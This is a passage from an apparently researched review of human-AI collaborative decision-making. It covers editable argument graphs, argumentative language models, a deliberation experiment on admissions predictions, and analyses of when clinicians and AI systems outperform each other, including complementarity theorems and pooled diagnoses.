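The original medication example has no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose "Prescribe X" has a base score of 0.5. "The symptoms match Y" supports it with a strength of 0.8, and "X works against Y" supports it with a strength of 0.7. Their combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, so "Prescribe X" scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.97.

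The physician now adds the contraindication, with a score of 0.9, as an attack on "X works against Y". The strength of that argument falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.07. But the matching symptoms still support the claim, so its score only drops to 0.91. If the contraindication attacks the claim as well, the claim's score falls to 0.46, and a system that recommends anything above 0.5 would no longer recommend X.

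| What the contraindication attacks | Combined support | Combined attack | Score of "Prescribe X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0 | 0.97 |
| "X works against Y" | 0.81 | 0 | 0.91 |
| "Prescribe X" | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The physician in the paper's example attacks only the argument that X is effective. Under DF-QuAD, that edit can't reverse the recommendation, however certain the physician is. Raising the contraindication's score from 0.9 to 1 would still leave "Prescribe X" at 0.90. In general, a claim that nothing attacks directly never falls below its base score, even if the user refutes every argument for it.

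A contraindication makes a drug dangerous without stopping it from working, so it most naturally attacks the claim itself. But attacking only the claim gives a score of 0.52, and the system would still narrowly recommend X. The problem this time is that the graph treats the two supports as separate reasons. In Toulmin's terms, the matching symptoms are a datum and the effectiveness of X is a warrant, and neither is much of a reason to prescribe X without the other. With this graph, a drug that did nothing against Y would still score 0.90, because the patient has Y.

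Merging the two into a single argument, "the patient has Y, which X treats", would fix this. That argument can't be more credible than its weaker half, so it scores at most 0.7. With the contraindication attacking the claim, "Prescribe X" then gets at most 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.40. The physician believes the same things about the patient and the drug in all these versions, and only the arrangement of the arguments differs. A user who can adjust the scores but doesn't check what attacks what, or which reasons depend on each other, could approve a recommendation that their own beliefs contradict.

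Vasileiou and colleagues envision systems in which a language model draws this graph. They cite evidence that language models do well on the separate steps of preparing an argument but worse when they must do them in sequence, because errors carry over from one step to the next.

### Systems that build such graphs

The first component that Vasileiou and colleagues describe already exists in *argumentative language models*, which judge whether claims are true. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) built these models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against, leaving out either if it can't produce a convincing one. In a larger version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes up to seven arguments including the claim. The same model then rates each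 argument from 0% to 100%, and DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim. The claim counts as true if its strength is above 0.5.

The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, another requires several steps of reasoning and the third comes from medical exam questions. They gave the claim itself either a neutral base score of 0.5 or the language model's own confidence that it was true. These are the results for the two strongest models, with one argument on each side:

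| Model and claims | Direct answer | Model's confidence alone | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, starting from the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 77% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method is about as accurate as ordinary prompting, with the advantage that people can inspect and contest the result. However, it is only this accurate when the claim starts from the model's own confidence. With a neutral start, so that the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy drops by 7 to 9 points. Adding arguments to the model's confidence raises accuracy by at most 2 points over using the confidence alone. Much of the accuracy thus comes from a single number that users can change,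 but they can't examine how the model arrived at it.

More recent tests are less favourable. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, on six collections of real debates and discussions, with tasks such as predicting who won a debate and how the US Supreme Court ruled. Argumentative language models were right about 65% of the time, compared with 74% when the model simply answered. The test is somewhat unfair because Freedman's team designed the method for checking claims, but a system for joint decisions would have to handle disputes of this kind.

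Han and colleagues did better by having the model argue from the standpoint of each actual speaker. They also took the claim's base score from a second model that specialises in choosing among fixed answers. This version reached 78.4%, but the second model alone reached 77.0%.

ArgRAG, by Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), comes closer to giving every argument a source. It retrieves documents relevant to a claim, and a language model labels which passages support or attack the claim and each other. All arguments start with a base score of 0.5, and the solver uses a rule other than DF-QuAD. Zhu and colleagues report strong accuracy on two fact-checking benchmarks, PubHealth and RAGuard. In the tests by Han and colleagues, ArgRAG did worse on some fact-checking collections than a language model that simply read the same documents.

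Han and colleagues' own fact-checking method did better than that simpler approach. It treats retrieved passages as arguments, lets the more credible of two conflicting passages attack the other, and computes Dung's grounded extension. But a language model then uses the result to give the final answer, so if a user corrected the graph of arguments, the answer might not change accordingly.

Freedman and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Under DF-QuAD, a claim's strength never falls when the score of an argument for it is raised, and never rises when the score of an argument against it is raised. An edit may still have no effect. For instance, if one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, adding another changes nothing. In the paper's example, a language model wrongly rejects a claim because of an opposing argument that it scored at 0.9. A user notices that the argument is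 fallacious and lowers its score to 0.5, which reverses the verdict.

The guarantee also applies to mistaken edits. In the ventilation example, Rago and colleagues calculated that the two options would tie if the user lowered the objection's score to 0.05. They present this as useful for engineers who think the ranking looks wrong, but warn against it where manipulation could be a problem. A reviewer who wants a particular answer can usually find an edit that produces it. Whether edits make the human and AI together more accurate therefore depends on how well the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones, as it does when the reviewer simply accepts or rejects a recommendation.

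*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents an online prototype where people can already try this kind of editing. They can change an argument's base score with a slider, add supporters and attackers, upload documents for the model to use, or make their case in a chat. The prototype allows only two layers of arguments below the claim, to avoid overloading users. But each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so there can still be 73 arguments, including the claim.

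These experiments scored the machines' own answers against benchmarks. They provide evidence that, at least on some tasks, a machine can argue in an editable form without losing much accuracy. They don't show whether people who edit the arguments make better decisions.

### An experiment in which people and an AI deliberate

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did measure people's decisions in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, using a conversation instead of a graph. Participants predicted whether a US university would admit applicants to a graduate programme. Each applicant's profile listed ten attributes, such as grades, test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters. The profiles were synthetic because real admissions data is private.

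The AI's predictions came from a linear model that was right 80% of the time on applicants it had not seen in training. But the researchers wanted cases that were difficult for both sides, so they chose four applicants on which it was right only half the time. The 153 participants, recruited online, had all gained admission to a US graduate programme themselves. They fell into three groups:

- 54 people made their predictions unaided.
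- 51 made a prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation and how much each attribute had contributed to it, and then made a final prediction.
- 48 deliberated with the AI.

Participants who deliberated began by using sliders to state how much each attribute raised or lowered the applicant's chances, which added up to an overall prediction. They then saw the AI's figure for each attribute. The program pointed out large differences and invited the participant to defend their view or question the AI's. GPT-3.5-turbo handled the conversation, but the opinions and statistics it used came from the linear model and that model's training data. For example, if a participant said that a grade average of 3.16 was fairly good, the program could compare it with other applicants' grades. Participants could change their sliders at any point.

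The AI changed its opinions too. After an exchange about an attribute, it moved to a weighted average of the two views:

new AI opinion = [(1 − U) × AI opinion + S × human opinion] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is the strength of the participant's argument on the same scale. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 13 points, while the participant thinks they lower it by 5. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.8, the two views have equal weight and the AI's estimate falls to +4. If the argument is weaker, with S at 0.2, the estimate falls only to +9.4.

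GPT-3.5-turbo determined S by rating the argument on nine qualities, including clarity, evidence and logic. The formula only ever moves the AI towards the participant, though by less if the argument is bad. A clear, well-organised argument for a mistaken view therefore moves it a long way. Ma and colleagues ask who would be accountable if this led the AI to abandon a correct prediction. Of the 48 participants, 19 felt that the AI listened to them and respected their opinions, 11 commented that it changed its mind too much, and 13 weren't sure why or how it had changed.

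Deliberation made people more accurate than a recommendation with an explanation did.

| | Deliberation | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

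The differences in accuracy, switching, following wrong answers and time are statistically significant, but the difference in rejecting right answers is not. So people who deliberated avoided more of the AI's mistakes without clearly losing more of its good advice. Fifteen of them noticed that the AI was biased by country. It added 11 points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for those from Asia.

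However, this result falls short of complementarity and even of augmentation. The unaided group's accuracy was between the other two groups', and deliberation was not significantly better than working alone. The AI did no better than chance on these four applicants, so ignoring it did no harm. Participants who deliberated mostly did ignore it, typically moving only 8.5% of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's, compared with 54% in the group that saw an explanation.

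The advantage might shrink a lot with a better AI. Suppose the AI were right 80% of the time and both groups accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Accuracy would be 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 53% = 65% with deliberation and 64% with an explanation, both far below the 80% the AI would score alone. People might well accept more of the right answers on easier cases, but the experiment can't show whether deliberation would help them do so.

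The finding about wrong answers also rests on just two applicants. Unlike the other participants, people in the deliberation group rated each attribute before seeing the AI's view, received extra statistics and discussed their disagreements. Ma and colleagues can't tell which of these made the difference.

### Whether correcting the AI takes longer than deciding alone

A physician might reach an equally good decision sooner without having to read, check and repair a network of arguments. Vasileiou and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether this is true, how easily people can find mistakes in the arguments, and whether checking them takes more mental effort.

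The first evidence, from Ma's experiment, is discouraging, at least for conversations. Unaided participants took a median of 23 seconds per applicant, about a tenth as long as deliberation took. At those speeds, 100 decisions would take about 40 minutes alone and six and a half hours with deliberation. In a pilot with eight or ten applicants, participants needed more than an hour, and after three or four applicants, many stopped discussing disagreements and just dragged the sliders. In the main experiment, people who deliberated didn't report significantly more mental effort than the others, but they were less satisfied than those who worked alone.

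People can save time by arguing with the AI only about disputed cases. Spending 236 seconds on each of the 34 disputed X-rays in the earlier example and 33 on each of the other 66 would take a little under three hours, but it would leave no chance of correcting the 8 shared errors. Ma and colleagues likewise recommend deliberation for difficult, high-stakes decisions, and not for repetitive ones such as content moderation.

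The effort would also be easier to justify if the system applied each correction to later cases. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that people's edits could help the system learn a profession's standards, such as how much risk doctors accept in a treatment. A surgeon's objection to the hospital factor might then improve predictions for later patients, although a mistaken one would do repeated harm.

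A fair test would also have to give people working alone the same amount of time. Ma's unaided participants could have spent four minutes on each applicant, but they had little reason to. If they had taken that long, they might have matched or even exceeded the accuracy of those who deliberated.

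## The view that gains come from different errors, with or without arguments

Participants in Ma's experiment spent about four minutes on each applicant when they deliberated with the AI. A hospital could settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI more quickly by asking a second doctor, or by using a formula that weighs the two answers. If gains come from different errors, accuracy depends only on which cases each party gets wrong and whose answer is used when they disagree. Conversation is one way to choose between the answers, and it is worth the extra time only if it settles more disagreements correctly than the faster methods do.

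Conversation could even do harm if it starts too early. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research on groups in which the first opinions swayed later ones, so that members came to share the same mistakes. Likewise, a doctor who hears an AI's persuasive argument before looking at the X-ray may repeat the AI's error instead of catching it.

### Eight ways a decision can turn out

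Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe each decision with three digits. These record whether the human's initial answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The human gives the initial answer before seeing the AI's. They call the eight possible combinations *reliance patterns*.

| Pattern | Human | AI | Final decision | What happened |
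|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | The reviewer kept a shared right answer |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | The reviewer abandoned a shared right answer |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | Good override of the AI |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | The reviewer gave in to the AI's mistake |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | The AI corrected the human |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | Bad override of the AI |
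| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | The reviewer corrected a shared error |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | The shared error remained |

Campagner and colleagues use these patterns to define two conditions. *Human correction* holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the human against the AI. This means Pr(101) > Pr(010), where Pr is the share of all decisions that have the pattern. *Algorithmic correction* holds if the human is wrong more often than right when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, or Pr(011) > Pr(100).

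If the reviewer never changes an answer that both parties gave, these two conditions together are equivalent to complementarity. The proof takes only addition and subtraction. The final decision is right in four of the patterns, and so is the AI:

Final decision right = Pr(111) + Pr(101) + Pr(011) + Pr(001)

AI right = Pr(111) + Pr(110) + Pr(011) + Pr(010)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels 111 and 011 and leaves

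Final − AI = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)].

The human is right in 111, 110, 101 and 100, so the same subtraction gives

Final − Human = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] − [Pr(110) − Pr(001)].

A reviewer who leaves agreements alone never produces 110 or 001, so the last bracket in both equations is zero. The final decision then beats the AI exactly when Pr(101) > Pr(010), and beats the human exactly when Pr(011) > Pr(100). Complementarity means beating both, so it holds exactly when both conditions do. If the AI is more accurate than the human, the first condition is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the human.

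Reviewers do sometimes change an answer on which they and the AI agreed. The general result, Theorem 4 in the paper, keeps the last bracket. Complementarity holds exactly when

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001) and

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001).

The right-hand side is the net damage from second-guessing agreements. A pair can still reach complementarity despite some of this damage if it settles its disagreements well enough. If the reviewer corrects more shared errors than they introduce, the right-hand side is negative and complementarity becomes easier to reach.

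These equations hold for any pair and any task because they make no assumption about how the reviewer reached the final decision. They apply whether the reviewer talked to the AI for an hour or saw only the word "fracture". This generality is the view's main strength, but it also means that the equations can't predict whether a new pair will succeed. Someone has to count the patterns first, which requires knowing the final decisions and the correct answers.

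### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven sets of medical decisions from earlier studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

In one set, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80% and the final decisions 77%. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 507 of 1,548 decisions. Human correction failed because the radiologists overruled the AI wrongly 238 times and correctly 202 times, a net loss of 36 right answers compared with the AI alone. They switched to the AI's answer in the other 67 cases, and this was right in 46 and wrong in 21. Where they had first agreed with the AI, they abandoned 11 right answers and corrected one error, a net loss of another 10.

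The result was very different for growths in the bowel. The data came from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips with help from a real AI tool. The endoscopists overruled the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. They gave in to its mistakes 540 times, but corrected their own with its help 827 times. They also corrected 245 errors they had shared with the AI and abandoned 173 right answers they had shared with it. Their final decisions were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI.

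Complementarity appeared in three of the seven sets. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published counts and cover only the cases where the clinician and the AI initially disagreed.

| Task | AI | Human alone | AI alone | Final | Good / bad overrides | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 16% | 9% |
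| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 34% | 22% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 81% | 10% |
| Growths in the bowel | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 77% | 36% |

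The spinal X-ray results illustrate the general trade-off. Orthopaedists abandoned 16 right answers they shared with the AI and corrected only 10 shared errors, a net loss of 6. But they overrode the AI correctly 36 more times than wrongly, and its advice corrected 33 more of their answers than it made wrong. The final decisions therefore included 30 more right answers than the AI gave and 27 more than the orthopaedists gave alone.

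In all four sets without complementarity, the AI was stronger than the clinicians, and they failed to correct its errors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that when an AI is much better than its users, people stop correcting the errors it still makes.

Their own counts don't support that explanation. In the four unsuccessful sets, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, including 440 of 507 for the radiologists reading knee scans. They overruled the AI often, but in many of those cases the AI was right. A simpler explanation is that a stronger AI gives clinicians fewer chances to correct it and more chances to overrule it wrongly. On the heart tracings, the AI was right in 173 of the 256 disagreements. Clinicians were much more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong, but they would have needed to follow it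 even more often to match its accuracy.

The colitis data support this reading. The endoscopists were worse than the heart specialists at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and when they disagreed with it, they rejected two thirds of its right answers. They still achieved complementarity because they had initially been right in 55% of the disagreements. In all three successful sets, the humans were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across many more experiments.

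The seven datasets don't show why some pairs succeed. Campagner and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the task and the clinicians the same, so any of the three could explain the differences. Five of the AIs were simulated, so the overlap between their errors and those of the clinicians is weak evidence about real systems. The paper reports no statistical tests, and the gain on colitis was only about 1.5 points. Some totals are also puzzling. For example, seven orthopaedists judging 12 X-rays should have made 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288.

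### Why no fixed rule is safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no simple rule for settling disagreements between a human and an AI is safe in general. This includes the rule of following whichever party is more confident.

Peng and colleagues assume that the question has two possible answers and that each party states a probability. Both parties are *calibrated*: of all the patients to whom a doctor gives a 40% chance of illness, exactly 40% are ill. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns an answer, which is always the same for the same pair. They call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, whatever the mix of cases. Reliability requires much less than complementarity, yet they prove that every reliable rule essentially follows the same party every time.

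The proof builds a set of cases on which a given rule fails, and a small example shows how. Suppose a clinic has 17 patients:

| Number of patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | ill |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | ill |

Both parties are calibrated. The doctor gives 40% to five patients, two of whom are ill, and the AI gives 80% to fifteen, twelve of whom are ill. If each party diagnoses illness whenever its probability is above 50%, the doctor is right on 15 patients and the AI on 14. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% for the three healthy patients, so it wrongly diagnoses them as ill and is right on 14 patients. Following the more confident party leads to the same mistakes.

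At a second clinic, also with 17 patients, the doctor and the AI swap roles. Across both clinics, each party alone is right on 29 of 34 patients, but both rules are right on only 28. Together, the two parties have enough information to get all 34 right. In these clinics, 40% from one party and 80% from the other always means the patient is healthy. But nobody could work this out from the two probabilities alone, because calibration describes how often each party is right overall, not how often it is right when the other disagrees.

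The theorem allows an exception when a calibrated party is completely certain, because that party must then be right and the rule can safely follow it. A hospital could therefore let one party decide everything except where the other is certain of an obvious mistake. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a party that is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right far less often in those where the other party disagrees.

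Peng and colleagues identify two other ways to avoid the result. If the parties' errors are independent, combining their answers can help, as in the classic argument that a majority of jurors is more reliable than one juror. But nobody can guarantee that a human and an AI err independently. The second way, which Peng and colleagues consider more promising, is to collect past cases with both parties' predictions and the correct answers, and learn from them when to trust each party.

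The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the aim is to give probabilities with a small squared error, averaging never does worse than the worse party. The theorem also covers only rules that use the two probabilities alone. A doctor who looks at the X-ray again, or asks the AI what it saw, may learn something about the patient that the numbers didn't contain. Campagner and colleagues allow for this by letting the final decision depend on the details of the case.

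### How different the errors have to be

Two parties that always make the same mistakes gain nothing from choosing between their answers. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate how much the errors can overlap before combining the answers stops helping. They study rules that use each party's answer and confidence, and they measure overlap by the correlation between the parties' errors. The correlation is 0 if the AI is wrong equally often whether the human is right or wrong, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same cases.

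Their model assumes that each party's evidence follows a bell curve whose centre, but not width, depends on whether the true answer is yes or no. From this they derive a threshold for the correlation. Below it, some confidence-based rule can achieve complementarity, and above it, none can. For two equally accurate parties that do little better than guessing, the threshold is about 0.5.

The exact formula shouldn't be used beyond that. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with two parties that are each right 80% of the time, and give a correlation threshold of 0.8. But for equal accuracy *a*, their published formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), or 3.2 when *a* is 0.8. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula would set no limit in this case. They also state that nearly perfect parties need almost uncorrelated errors, but the formula gives the opposite. In a footnote, they restrict the formula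 to accuracies near chance and refer readers to a longer version of the paper for the rest.

The data support the general idea better. Guo and colleagues formed 4,000 human-AI pairs from 145 people and 20 AI models that had sorted images into 16 categories, then combined each pair's answers. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

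A forecaster also may not know how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can be sure of gaining from the AI's forecasts, where a gain means augmentation, not complementarity. They assume that the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's resemble them. This assumption is realistic for a scientist who can ask a language model to predict hundreds of experiments but can run only a few.

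Their method uses only the part of the AI's forecast that the person could not have predicted from their own. Suppose that when a forecaster expects an effect of 5, the AI usually predicts 6, but this time it predicts 9. The surprise is 3, and the forecaster moves a small part of the way in that direction. This is guaranteed to reduce the squared error on average if

γ < δ × (the share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is noise).

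Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. γ is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the person considers possible. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2. For a better forecaster, with only 10% noise, it must be below 0.04. So the better the person forecasts, the less the errors can overlap before the guarantee disappears. If the errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, the condition holds however weak the AI is, as long as δ is above zero. Someone who knew exactly how good the AI was would not need this condition and could benefit from any new information the AI provided.

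Human and AI errors do overlap, though how much varies by task. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, a model from 2025, and a smaller version of it. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about real events from the ForecastBench collection, but only 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some overlap in event forecasts is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens.

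The researchers then tried prompts designed to make the AI's errors differ from people's, such as asking it to reason as a contrarian. The contrarian prompt lowered the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.50, which still left almost nothing to gain. On the social science experiments, it lowered the correlation to −0.34, and no other prompt made the correlation negative. The contrarian forecasts alone were less accurate than the ordinary ones, with a squared error of 0.035 instead of 0.029. But combining them with the human forecasts reduced the humans' error by 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary forecasts. They helped more because their errors differed more from people's, although both gains were small.

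### Settling disagreements with a second opinion

Berger and colleagues propose a method without discussion, which they call a *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and decides.

If all errors are independent, its accuracy is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* that of the AI. The tree is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

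*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

If doctors are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. A majority vote among three doctors is right only 78.4% of the time. The tree also needs fewer doctors, an average of 1.38 per case, compared with 2.42 for the majority vote if the third doctor votes only when the first two disagree. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%, the tree no longer beats the AI alone, because when two such doctors agree against the AI, they are more likely to be wrong than right.

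Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing data from six tasks: two on diagnosing skin cancer, two on forecasting world events, one on spotting deepfake videos, and one on predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested. They simulated the procedure by combining answers that people had given separately. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people on every task, by between 2.3 and 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also did better than a majority of 15 people.

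But the tree was less accurate than the AI alone on all six tasks, including one on which the AI was only slightly better than the people. Since the tree never changes an agreed answer, Campagner's proof implies that when two people overruled the AI, they must have been wrong more often than right. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the AI's. A second person therefore tended to share the first one's mistakes and did not supply the independent judgment that the formula assumes.

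A hospital might still prefer the tree to the AI alone for reasons other than average accuracy. At least one person approves every decision, and the hospital can adjust the tree to the seriousness of different errors. If missing a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital can set the AI to report cancer at a lower probability, so that more cases count as cancer unless two doctors agree that they aren't.

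### Pooling diagnoses

The best evidence that pairs can gain without exchanging reasons comes from open-ended diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written patient descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online training platform. Physicians had given 40,762 responses to them, each listing one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

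A program translated all the answers into a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. It then scored each diagnosis 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and multiplied the score by a weight for its source. Each model had its own weight, and all physicians shared one. The researchers set the weights on one fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

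This method can find an answer that nobody ranked first. Suppose a physician lists sarcoidosis first, one model lymphoma and another a fungal infection, but all three put tuberculosis second. With equal weights, tuberculosis scores 1.5 and each of the others scores 1. If the patient does have tuberculosis, pooling has corrected all three errors, which would have been impossible by choosing among the three first-ranked diagnoses.

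A single physician combined with a single model was more accurate than either alone. This complementarity occurred even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Adding more physicians improved the results further. All five models pooled did better than 85% of physicians, but adding physicians to the pool still helped.

Physicians and models made different enough errors to make this possible. Depending on the model, the AI left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. When the physician missed it, the models listed it in 31% to 51% of cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom favoured the same wrong diagnosis. But the models often shared one another's mistakes, so a physician added something that another model would not have.

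Open-ended questions make pooling easier. On a yes-or-no question, two parties that are both wrong must give the same answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. The vocabulary in this study contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses while support for the right one adds up. This is hard to reconcile with another formula by Guo and colleagues, in which the tolerable correlation shrinks as the number of possible answers grows and would be almost zero with tens of thousands of them. Pooling helped even though physicians and models tended to miss the same cases. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in at most 38% of those that a model missed.

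However, Zöller and colleagues only calculated the pooled answers, and no doctor saw or acted on them. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and the researchers expect smaller gains in ordinary practice. The five models are also well behind current ones, and the best of them gained least from a physician's help. If newer models miss fewer diagnoses, a physician has fewer to add, unless those the models still miss are easy for physicians.

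### How a reviewer could know who is wrong

Pooling avoids the question of who is right in a particular case by relying on past performance. Zöller's team could set its weights because it had the correct diagnoses for hundreds of earlier cases. A doctor with a new AI, or a scientist predicting the result of an experiment nobody has run, has no such record. They have to judge from the case itself whether the AI is wrong.

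Campagner and colleagues attribute this ability to *metacognitive sensitivity*, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. A radiologist who has it will defend an answer they are sure of and give way on one they doubt. This is plausible, but the seven datasets as they analysed them contain no measure of confidence, so they could not check whether the more successful clinicians had more of this sensitivity. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to meet the conditions their theorems require. They suggest training people on examples of the AI's errors, having them answer before they see its advice, and showing where the AI is uncertain. They are wary of explanations that argue for the AI's answer, since persuasive ones can increase deference, and would rather the AI gave information about its reliability or alternative hypotheses.

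*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares pairs with an imaginary judge who picks the better of the two answers in every case. By definition, no method that only chooses between the two answers can beat this judge. The standard is too strict as a test of whether a pair is useful, since a pair can fall well short of it and still do better than either party alone. But it shows how much pairs could gain by settling disagreements better. On the knee scans, the judge would have been right 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the radiologists' final decisions. For the growths in the bowel, the figures are 87% and 80%.

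A pair can go beyond this limit only by correcting errors that both parties made. The endoscopists did so 245 times, and pooled rankings can do so when the right diagnosis is further down several lists. Conversation might do so too, which is why Guo and colleagues exclude it from their results. A supporter of this view can therefore still find a use for arguments, in settling disagreements and in finding new answers, but would want to see them do better than a second opinion that took just as long.

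## The view that the more accurate party should decide alone

The second-opinion method of Berger and colleagues was less accurate than the AI alone on all six tasks. Results like this suggest that when an AI is clearly more accurate than the people who review its answers, they should accept all of them. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate way of working together should first show that it does better than accepting every answer.

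The case for deferring to the AI grows stronger as AI improves. Among the 100 X-rays, the AI is right on 22 of the disputed cases and the doctor on 12. If the doctor overrules half of the AI's wrong answers in these disputes and a quarter of its right ones, the pair gains 6 correct answers and loses 5.5, so it does very slightly better than the AI alone.

Now suppose the hospital buys an AI that is right on 95 X-rays instead of 80, while the doctor still gets 70 right. The AI might then be right on 29 disputed cases and the doctor on only 4. If the doctor is as good at spotting the AI's mistakes as before, overruling it gains 2 correct answers and loses about 7. To break even, the doctor would have to overrule the new AI's wrong answers at more than seven times the rate of its right ones, compared with nearly twice the rate for the old AI. Even a doctor who settled every dispute correctly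 would add only 4 correct answers.

Some researchers reject the comparison with the AI alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant comparison is between doctors with AI and doctors without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. That test makes sense for a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge, but it can't show how much accuracy the hospital gives up by doing so. Anyone deciding whether to require oversight needs to know that.

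### Doctors with and without a language model

Much of the recent work responds to a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, the trial gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some used only their usual reference sources, while others also had GPT-4. The trial also tested GPT-4 alone. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

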